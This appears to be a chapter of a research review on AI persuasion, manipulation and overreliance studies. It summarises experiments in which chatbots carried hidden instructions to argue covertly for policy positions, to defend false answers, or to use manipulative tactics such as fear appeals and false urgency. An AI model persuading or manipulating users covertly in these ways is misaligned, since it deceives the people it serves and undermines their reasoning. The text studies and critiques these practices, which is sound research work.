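Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps in the same people through a field experiment, a randomized experiment conducted while people go about activities they would largely do anyway. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled.

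For the first four weeks, participants got used to the platform and earned money for weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their trust in the platform rose slightly over this period. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks:

- The covert group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
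- The control group (1,106 people) used the same assistant without that instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to bring up basic income, but only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. People who were neutral about basic income heard arguments for or against it, with the side chosen at random. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

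Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, compared with 0.36 SD for one overt conversation. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the overt conversation moved it by 21 points.

The smaller estimate is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and the estimate is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test for an effect in the intended direction. None of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment period showed a detectable effect. The true effect might be zero, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

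The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. To create more openings, they gave all three groups an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

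Pilot tests had suggested that the assistant would mention basic income much more often. When the researchers replayed the opening messages of earlier conversations to the assistant, it mentioned basic income in 30% of them when told to argue for the policy and in 23% when told to argue against it. Those messages came from weeks when participants were completing paid tasks, including researching economic data. The assigned tasks may therefore have made chances to bring up the policy look more common than they were once people chose their own subjects.

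### Splitting the tenfold gap

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they receive it. To compare it fairly with the effect of the overt conversation, Velez and colleagues also estimated a complier effect, the effect on people who received the treatment because they were assigned to it.

The calculation divides the intention-to-treat effect by the increase in exposure that assignment caused. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who saw any mention because the assistant sometimes brought up basic income without arguing its assigned side. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, and the researchers' unrounded figures give 0.068.

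| Step | Change in effect (SD) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| From everyone in the covert group to those it reached | 0.034 to 0.068 | about 2 |
| From those reached covertly to the overt conversation | 0.068 to 0.36 | about 5 |
| Whole gap | 0.034 to 0.36 | about 10 |

Failure to reach people therefore accounts for the smaller part of the gap. If the covert mentions had been as persuasive as the overt conversation, reaching half of the participants would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. In the Medicare and citizenship studies, by contrast, lack of exposure accounted for more of the gap in knowledge than weaker learning did.

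The factor of 2 is more certain than the factor of 5 because it depends only on how many people heard the argument, which the researchers could count from the conversation logs. The factor of 5 depends on a noisy estimate of attitudes. The complier effect has a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.136 SD, so the overt conversation could have been less than three times as effective as the covert mentions, or many times as effective.

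The division also assumes that the hidden instruction affected people only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. If half-hearted mentions of that side also changed some minds, the true complier effect is smaller than 0.068 and the second factor is larger than 5.

### Why the covert mentions were weak

The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in overt ones. If persuasion rose in proportion to length, 54 words would move people by about 0.09 SD, not far from the complier effect of 0.068.

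Length alone does not explain all of the evidence, though. Participants who heard the assigned argument at all heard it in an average of 2.7 conversations, so the proportional rule would predict a larger effect than the researchers found. The researchers also used conversations from before the treatment to predict which participants would give the assistant the most openings to make the argument. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. With effects this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

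Delay probably explains another part of the gap. People in the overt group gave their opinions minutes after the conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, Velez and colleagues found a complier effect of 0.14 SD, which reduces the gap from a factor of 5 to about 2.6. They chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people who discuss money the day before a survey may differ from others, so the figure is only suggestive.

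Other experiments make such fading plausible. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale within five weeks. In the follow-up of AI and human persuaders described earlier, little of the effect remained after ten months. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Their experiment therefore compares what remained of the effect of eight weeks of mentions with the immediate effect of one conversation.

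The instruction was also deliberately restrained. A second model checked each mention, and if one in a reply's last paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. When the assistant argued against basic income, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. A company less concerned about detection could have its assistant argue more forcefully.

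In the third week of an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer detectable.

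In the pilot, the persuasion was covert but the topic was assigned, and the effect was more than twice the complier effect for basic income. This suggests that secrecy was not the main weakness of the covert mentions. The pilot can't confirm this, because it also had a different subject, a more forceful instruction and a comparison group that also heard arguments about social media.

Weak models are an unlikely explanation. In a separate test with 1,000 people on Prolific, openly persuasive conversations about basic income with the platform's two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD among voters recruited by email. The two experiments may have differed in more than their participants, but if the researchers had used the Prolific results for their comparison, the gap would have looked 16-fold or 24-fold instead of tenfold.

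### What users noticed

Stronger persuasion might have driven users away from the platform. Even with the restrained instruction, the covert group rated the platform higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and on seeming biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. Participants rated the overt chatbot far worse, scoring its conversation 1.55 SD higher than a chat about autumn on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias.

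Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would find it hard to persuade users both strongly and secretly. Participants' ratings support this more than their behavior does. The covert group trusted the platform about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. However, participants had a financial reason to keep using the platform, so their steady use does not show that customers who weren't paid would have stayed. Nor can we conclude from participants' stated reluctance that customers would have left.

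### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Whether they are right depends on the question a reader is using the experiments to answer.

| Question | Estimate from the experiment |
|---|---|
| How far does one openly persuasive conversation move people just afterwards? | 0.36 SD |
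| How far did the covert mentions move the people they reached? | 0.068 SD |
| How far did the hidden instruction move the average user? | 0.034 SD |

The first estimate can be correct even though the third is smaller. It measures what happens if the conversation takes place, so assigned exposure is part of the question. Assigned exposure becomes an artifact when someone uses the result to predict how a hidden instruction would affect everyone who uses a chatbot. The same is true of the longer arguments and the immediate measurement, which are features of a persuasive conversation but not of eight weeks of passing mentions.

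The 0.36 SD may be partly an artifact even as an answer to the first question. The ratings just before and after the overt conversation were a cue to the study's purpose, and the covert group had much less information about it. If the overt conversation produced a demand effect of 0.21 SD, the average in the meta-analysis described earlier, only 0.15 SD of real persuasion would remain, about twice the complier effect. That average may well be too high here, because those studies manipulated demand on purpose. Still, demand and delay together could account for much of the fivefold difference.

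The study's design also makes covert persuasion look more effective than it would be on a commercial platform. Paying participants for ten conversations a week and adding economics stories and suggested topics probably gave the assistant more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. The researchers estimate that without the added features, the assistant would have needed 11 more weeks to reach as many people.

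The consent form may have had the opposite effect, because it told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a detailed warning about a chatbot's aims roughly halved the chatbot's effect. The consent form's warning was only a general sentence, read weeks before the treatment began, so it probably had a much smaller effect. People in the overt group had read it too, so it could have lowered both estimates but is unlikely to have created the gap between them.

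The choice of subject makes the result harder to generalize to other subjects. The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about money. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. An assistant instructed to argue about abortion would rarely get the chance, and the users it reached would already have made up their minds. A company could instead slant answers on many subjects at once, which the experiment did not test. That would reach more users but also give outside auditors more chances to notice.

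The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and about half of the users assigned to groups were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of registered voters in the three states. Both effects could differ among people who would never join such a study.

The result also concerns an assistant that has to wait for a chance to raise the subject. Assigned conversations are a closer model of what happens when users themselves ask a chatbot how to vote, because those users have already chosen the topic and are paying attention. Such requests seem to be rare, judging by usage logs, but for the people who make them, the estimate from survey experiments may be more accurate than the average across all users.

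If the covert effect is real, a hidden instruction on a platform that people already use could move average opinion further than a far more persuasive chatbot that voters have to seek out, because the instruction reaches every user. An openly persuasive conversation would have to reach about 9% of users (0.034 / 0.36) to move average opinion as far as the covert instruction did. In the paid Meta trial by Chen and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the invitation sent at least two messages.

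## Artificial tasks in studies of reliance on AI

Participants in reliance studies rarely ask their own questions. The researchers choose the questions, decide how often the AI will be wrong and set the reward for a right answer. Each choice can change how often participants accept wrong advice.

### Measuring reliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) sort decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer.

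| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose an AI answers 30 questions, 24 correctly and 6 wrongly, and a participant accepts 21 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones.

- Overreliance is the share of wrong answers accepted: 4 / 6, or 67%.
- Underreliance is the share of correct answers rejected: 3 / 24, or 12.5%.
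- Appropriate reliance is the share of all answers handled correctly: (21 + 2) / 30, or 77%.

Only six answers determine this person's overreliance, so rejecting one more wrong answer would lower it from 67% to 50%. Appropriate reliance also depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepts every answer has an appropriate reliance of 80% in this example and would have 98% with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, although their overreliance is 100% in both cases.

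People can agree with an AI without relying on it. A participant who ignores the AI and guesses will match half of its wrong answers if there are two options, and a quarter of them if there are four. Researchers can ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice, as Almog did with blurred images, and count how often people switch to it. But committing to an answer first makes people think harder about the advice, so this method may underestimate overreliance in settings where the AI's answer appears straight away.

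### Predicting the AI's answer

A proxy task stands in for the task that researchers care about. In research on AI explanations, a common proxy task is predicting what the AI will decide, when researchers want to know how well people decide with its help. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two tasks in separate experiments on Mechanical Turk.

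Both experiments used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was wrong 25% of the time. In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. For half of the meals, the explanation listed ingredients the AI had recognised, and for the other half it showed four pictures of meals the AI had classed as similar.

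| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred the similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trust with similar meals (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People who judged the meals had only two options, so anyone who answered wrongly after a wrong recommendation had agreed with the AI. By this measure, overreliance was 37% when the AI's explanation showed similar meals and 52% when it listed ingredients. Accuracy on the proxy task did not reveal this difference, and people's preference between the two explanations was reversed from one task to the other.

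Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task makes people study the explanation, because they cannot predict the AI's answer without it. People making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the proxy experiment. Thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely, but 11 people, mostly graduate students, are too few to establish this.

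The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because the proxy task paid $2 for about seven minutes and the decision task paid $5 for about ten, which may have affected effort. However, both experiments gave the same main results when repeated. People in the proxy experiment also happened to prefer the explanation that led to less overreliance, while people making the actual decisions preferred the one that led to more. Asking people which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to choose one, even when the task is realistic.

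Safety researchers cannot always avoid proxy tasks, since they cannot ask participants to build a weapon with a chatbot's help. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first testing a proxy on other safe tasks, and using it to draw conclusions about a dangerous task only if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This would rule out the worst proxies, but one that barely passed would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the test would not show whether the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task.

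### Error rates chosen by the researchers

The AI was wrong on 20% of the questions in most of the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and on 25% in those by Buçinca and colleagues. Few people would keep using a tool for routine work if it failed that often, but researchers have practical reasons for these rates. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, more than half of participants who complete 30 tasks will never see an error, and each person would need to complete 300 tasks to see an average of six errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues also wanted the AI to be about as accurate as people working alone, who got 83.5% of the answers right in pilot tests. If the AI had been much more accurate, participants could have done well by accepting all of its answers.

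Many of these studies use no AI. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes the practice of showing participants answers that researchers have written in advance, which gives the researchers full control over the errors. Participants who realize there is no AI may respond differently, and those who believe there is one are responding partly to a description of an AI, as in the placebo experiments.

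Some researchers also misstate the AI's accuracy. Collins discusses a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions that matched this figure. In the main task, the AI was only 58.3% accurate. The researchers defended the gap as realistic, since an AI can do worse on new data than it did in testing. Collins objects that the participants had been given good reasons to trust the AI. Their overreliance is better evidence of how people act on false information about a tool than of whether they are naturally too trusting.

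High error rates can also make people look better at finding mistakes. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Participants had to search every image, so the increase was not due to skipping the task. If people check AI answers in the same way, those who catch most errors in a study with a 25% error rate may miss a much larger share when errors are rare. The size of the increase may be different, though, because judging an argument is different from searching for an object.

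### When checking pays

People may also decide, quite sensibly, not to check at all. If checking always catches an error, it pays when:

**probability of an error × loss from accepting it > cost of checking**

Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs 50p and checking an answer takes time and effort worth 5p. Checking is then worthwhile if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. The table shows what one person would do, first in a laboratory and then at work, if they knew the error rate and always chose the option with the lower expected cost.

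| | Laboratory | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 30% | 2% |
| Expected loss from not checking an answer | 15p | 1p |
| Cost of checking an answer | 5p | 5p |
| Cheaper choice | Check | Accept |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 0 of 30 | 2 of 2 |
| Measured overreliance | 0% | 100% |
| Total cost per 100 answers | £5 | £1 |

This person follows the same rule in both places but looks vigilant in the laboratory and complacent at work, where checking everything would cost £5 to prevent losses of £1. A laboratory finding that people missed 0% of errors would badly mislead an employer who expected staff to catch the rare errors at work. Even if staff missed 100% of those errors, that would not show they were careless.

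The calculation changes if mistakes cost more at work than in the study. With a 2% error rate, a 5p check is worth making once the loss exceeds £2.50, so a nurse should check an AI's calculation of a drug dose even if the AI is nearly always right. Checking is less worthwhile if it misses errors. If a check catches only 70%, the error rate has to exceed about 14% before a 5p check is worth making to avoid a 50p loss.

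Sensible people can also look complacent in a laboratory. If participants receive the same payment whether their answers are right or wrong, they have no financial reason to check the AI's output, however often it is wrong. They may still check out of pride or curiosity, or because someone is watching.

### Mazes worth one cent or fifty

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people respond to these costs and benefits. Participants from Prolific had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In one experiment, 114 people solved large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Each person earned one cent for every correct answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

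Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth 50 cents than when it was worth one cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). This appears to be in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion about 2.5 times as high with the one-cent bonus. If people accepted half of the wrong suggestions for 50 cents, they would accept about 72% for one cent.

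The basic payment in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. With an error rate of 20%, checking a suggestion would gain an average of 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. Participants who valued their time at the basic rate should therefore have spent no more than about half a second checking for the small bonus, but up to 30 seconds for the large one. Tracing a path through a maze of that size takes longer than half a second, so it was reasonable to accept the suggestion without checking when the bonus was one cent.

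The same people experienced both bonuses, so they could easily tell that the researchers had raised the reward and that they might expect more effort. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people behave when the stakes matter in ordinary life, since even 50 cents is trivial compared with a lost job or a missed diagnosis.

Making the AI's suggestions easier to check had a similar effect. When the AI highlighted its route, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the large mazes, but not in the smaller ones, which were easier to solve without help. In a small exploratory test, the display turned the route blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. A study may therefore find anything from high overreliance to almost none, depending on how easily participants can spot the AI's errors.

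Boredom can make checking the AI feel like more effort as a study goes on. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues list earlier studies with between 20 and 50 tasks and ask whether having so many tasks produces the overreliance those studies report. They had 47 people guess the occupations described in 50 short biographies, with one wrong AI suggestion in every five. Among people who did all the tasks in one sitting, overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five tasks, or 13 points from the first block to the last.

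Other participants did the same tasks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart, but their overreliance was no lower on average. Several complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have removed one source of annoyance but added another. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it. The experiment had too few participants to separate these explanations, but it shows that a study of 50 tasks may report more overreliance than a study of five.

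### Acting out a medical case

In many studies of medical advice, healthy people read about an invented patient and decide what that patient should do. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) summarises a large study of this kind, in which Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Participants who used a language model were no better than a control group at choosing the right level of care, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions, although the models did well when tested alone. Participants left out information and had trouble using the models' suggestions.

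It is unclear how much of this failure came from having participants act out a case. People with stomach pain can say where it hurts, and have a strong reason to mention everything that worries them. Someone playing a patient knows only what the description contains and loses nothing by forgetting some of it. A chatbot might therefore help real patients more than it helped these participants.

Written cases can also make the task too easy. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a study of programs that advise people whether to seek care, warns that real patients may describe their complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than someone copying details from a structured case. Participants in a chatbot study can paste in a description that a clinician has already organised, including details a patient may not know are worth mentioning, such as a sore calf after a long flight.

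Many studies of symptom-checking apps also use the same 45 cases, or cases written in the same way, according to *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*. Clinicians wrote the 45 cases for a 2015 study, drawing on sources such as medical textbooks. Critics have questioned which symptoms such cases cover and noted that clinicians may describe symptoms differently from patients. If the cases are unrepresentative, several studies can reach the same result and still be wrong about real patients.

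Until recently, researchers had little evidence from anything but artificial tasks. A 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found four studies of how accurately language models advise people on seeking care. Three used invented cases, one used records of real patients, and none let patients enter their own symptoms.

Researchers have since begun to study patients with real appointments. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to a chatbot up to five days before seeing a clinician. The chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This shows an AI can get useful information from real patients, but the study had no comparison group and did not measure overreliance.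 A physician watched every conversation and corrected any errors immediately afterwards, so patients had little chance to act on wrong advice.

Researchers use invented patients mainly because they can give a healthy volunteer wrong advice about an imaginary heart attack and see whether the volunteer accepts it, which they can't do to someone with chest pain.

Studies of real patients also lose many participants. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned 5,960 users of a health app to one of three versions, but only 1,656 started a conversation, and 43% of the conversations were empty or unrelated to health. The analysis included 802 people (13% of those assigned), who completed the preparation in only 58% of the conversations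 analysed. Paid volunteers would probably have finished, so their results would have reflected more thorough use of the tool than most people chose.

People who used a version with structured guidance felt better prepared than those who used a basic chatbot (74% compared with 57%). However, patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. So feeling well prepared is not good evidence that someone received good advice, and it does not show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

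### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used the most extreme error rate in recent work. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

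Participants knew from the consent form that the study involved some deception. The instructions in the first two experiments described "an advisor" that might not always be correct, and told participants to think critically. The instructions did not say that the advisor was an AI or that it had been told to argue for a particular answer. Participants in the first three experiments were students who received course credit, and nobody in any of the four experiments earned more for answering correctly.

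The researchers told some participants the correct answer after each conversation and gave others no feedback. The table shows how many participants chose the model's answer after the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
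| 3 | Participant was sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Participant was sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to trust the bad assistant less. In the first experiment, the share who accepted its answer when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. It then rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because people were unsure about the last question. Without feedback, four previous wrong answers had no detectable effect on whether people followed the assistant. The 10-point gap in the third experiment could easily be chance.

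People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In their first conversation, before the model had a track record, participants in the first two experiments accepted 84% of its arguments for a true answer and 57% of those for a false one. In the second experiment, they also rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one. But they followed both models equally often on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

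In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited through Prolific received advice from a newer model or from another participant, with feedback in every case. They ended up with their advisor's answer in 83% of conversations with the model and 65% of conversations with another person. The advisor's record also made more difference when the advisor was a model. On the last question, 90% of people followed a model that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

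Participants who failed to adjust to an assistant that was always wrong would probably not adjust after four conversations with one that was wrong 10% of the time, because they would have fewer errors to notice. At an error rate of 2%, there is a 92% chance that all four answers would be correct, so even with perfect feedback, participants would usually have no errors to learn from.

But the design made learning unusually hard, because the model agreed with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, whether it was always right or always wrong. Outside the experiment, people can judge an advisor partly by how often it contradicts what they know. Someone who gets 80% of two-option questions right will agree with a perfect advisor 80% of the time and with an always-wrong one only 20% of the time. The researchers removed this clue to isolate the effect of feedback, so people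 may be better at spotting a bad assistant on subjects they know well.

The results also cannot show how often people accept errors from an ordinary chatbot. The researchers instructed the model to defend false answers as persuasively as possible, whereas most chatbot errors are accidental. They also chose questions that people found difficult. In the first two experiments, participants were only about 20% confident in their original answer to the last question. It is reasonable to follow a knowledgeable-sounding advisor then, especially for someone whose own chatbot is usually right. The third experiment gives stronger evidence of overreliance, because the model persuaded almost half of the people who received no feedback to give up a correct answer, even though they had been 95% confident in it on average. But even these participants had no money to lose by being wrong, and they could not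 look up the answer without breaking the study's rules.

### Professionals doing their own work

Professionals differ from these participants in ways that both reduce and increase reliance on AI. They know their subject, so they can check AI output more easily and accurately, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. But they may also be short of time and see so few errors that they stop looking for them.

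The limited evidence available does not uniformly show overreliance. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The model did well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. They may have rejected good suggestions, which would be underreliance, or failed to ask for them. Although the participants were professionals, the task was still artificial because they worked on written test cases.

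*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment during ordinary medical practice. In June 2025, researchers randomly split 179 physicians into two groups. Some patients of the 117 physicians in the first group would have access to a medical chatbot, and no patients of the 62 in the second group would. The researchers then randomly chose which of the first group's patients got access. That group had 5,838 completed visits by patients with access and 5,828 by patients without it, and the second group had 6,010 visits. Comparing patients of the same physicians shows how access directly affected prescriptions and other treatment decisions. Comparing the two groups of physicians shows whether seeing patients who had used the chatbot also changed how physicians treated their other patients.

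The decisions in this experiment affected real patients, so participants already had a reason to care about them. But a changed prescription is not necessarily a mistake. To calculate overreliance, the researchers would have to establish which advice was wrong and whether anyone followed it, often without a definite correct answer. In laboratory studies, researchers know which advice is wrong on every question because they plant the errors themselves.

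Figures such as the 52% overreliance that Buçinca and colleagues found with ingredient lists therefore have no direct counterpart at work, and no single correction would convert them into workplace figures. An accountant who can verify a total in seconds and would lose a client over a mistake has good reason to check more than a paid volunteer does, while an office worker who receives hundreds of nearly perfect summaries a week has good reason to check less.

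## Stakes, outcomes and control groups in manipulation evaluations

Researchers who study reliance can plant a wrong answer in a quiz without hurting anyone. Manipulation is harder to test because the feared outcome is harm, such as lost savings or a refused treatment, and researchers are not allowed to cause serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues, who ran Google DeepMind's manipulation study, therefore measured changes in belief and behaviour that would do participants little or no harm. They used invented products, offered small bonuses and told participants the truth afterwards.

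Process harm is an attempt to get around someone's reasoning, which wrongs the person even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. A full test of manipulation would have to show that manipulative tactics changed someone's beliefs or behaviour and that the change left them worse off, but research ethics largely rules out showing that people were left worse off.

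### Nine experiments in three countries

The study, published in March 2026, consists of nine experiments with 10,101 participants. They cover public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- In the explicit steering group, participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
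- In the non-explicit steering group, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- In the control group, participants did not talk to an AI. They turned over cards that favoured one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one of which involved money.

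| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Support or oppose a policy | Split an imaginary $1,000 between a stable and a risky fund | Choose between two food supplements |
| Action without money | Sign a petition | Ask to see a financial adviser | Ask to see a health adviser |
| Action with money | Donate part of a bonus | Invest a $1 bonus | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |
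| Control cards | Arguments supposedly summarised from Google results | Supposed analysts' opinions | Supposed focus-group reviews |

The researchers measured belief change in two ways, depending on where people started. People who were neutral or already leaned towards the persuader's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint.

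### More manipulative tactics, similar results

The table gives odds ratios relative to the control cards, with explicit steering before the slash and non-explicit steering after it.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Action without money | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
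| Action with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs and won signatures more often than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In finance, both changed beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus, without a clear effect on requests for advice. In health, the chatbot outperformed the cards only at flipping beliefs, and only with explicit steering. With non-explicit steering, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

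The researchers used another language model to check the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. That model detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four public policy outcomes differed significantly between the two steering groups. Across all three domains, explicit steering had a significantly larger effect than non-explicit steering on three of the 12 outcomes.

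Both versions of the chatbot were trying to persuade people without revealing their goal, so the comparison measures only what additional tactics contribute. It does not show that manipulative tactics are harmless or useless. The groups' experiences also differed less than the percentages suggest. If each reply had an independent chance of containing a tactic, about 84% of people with explicit steering would encounter at least one tactic in five replies, but so would about 37% of the others. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

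Errors in detecting the tactics could also hide a relationship. The detecting model matched expert labels on 95% of a set of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

Some tactics may also work while others backfire. Maligning an outside group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with larger changes, and appeals to fear or guilt with smaller ones. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

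### The control cards

An odds ratio depends as much on the control group's results as on the chatbot group's. The counts Akbulut and colleagues published show how much the cards mattered for people who started out neutral or already agreed with the persuader.

| Strengthened belief | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cards | 17% | 47% | 58% |
| After the chatbot, explicit steering | 49% | 56% | 59% |
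| Odds ratio | 4.76 | 1.46 | 1.04 |

The ranking of the domains by odds ratio for strengthened belief comes mostly from the control groups. The chatbot strengthened beliefs most often in health, yet health had the lowest odds ratio because its cards were stronger. If the health and finance cards had swapped strengths, the odds ratio would have been about 7 in health and about 0.7 in finance. The cards do not explain every difference between the domains, since the explicitly steered chatbot flipped 65% of its opponents in finance and 55% in health.

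The researchers suggest that participants may have found reviews more appealing than analysts' opinions or search results. The health cards carried invented testimonials, one of which called a sleeping tablet "a total lifesaver". A company that showed customers such reviews would be giving them false evidence, so the health control group was also exposed to something close to manipulation. The chatbot may still have influenced participants, since an odds ratio of 1.04 means only that it did about as well as fake reviews.

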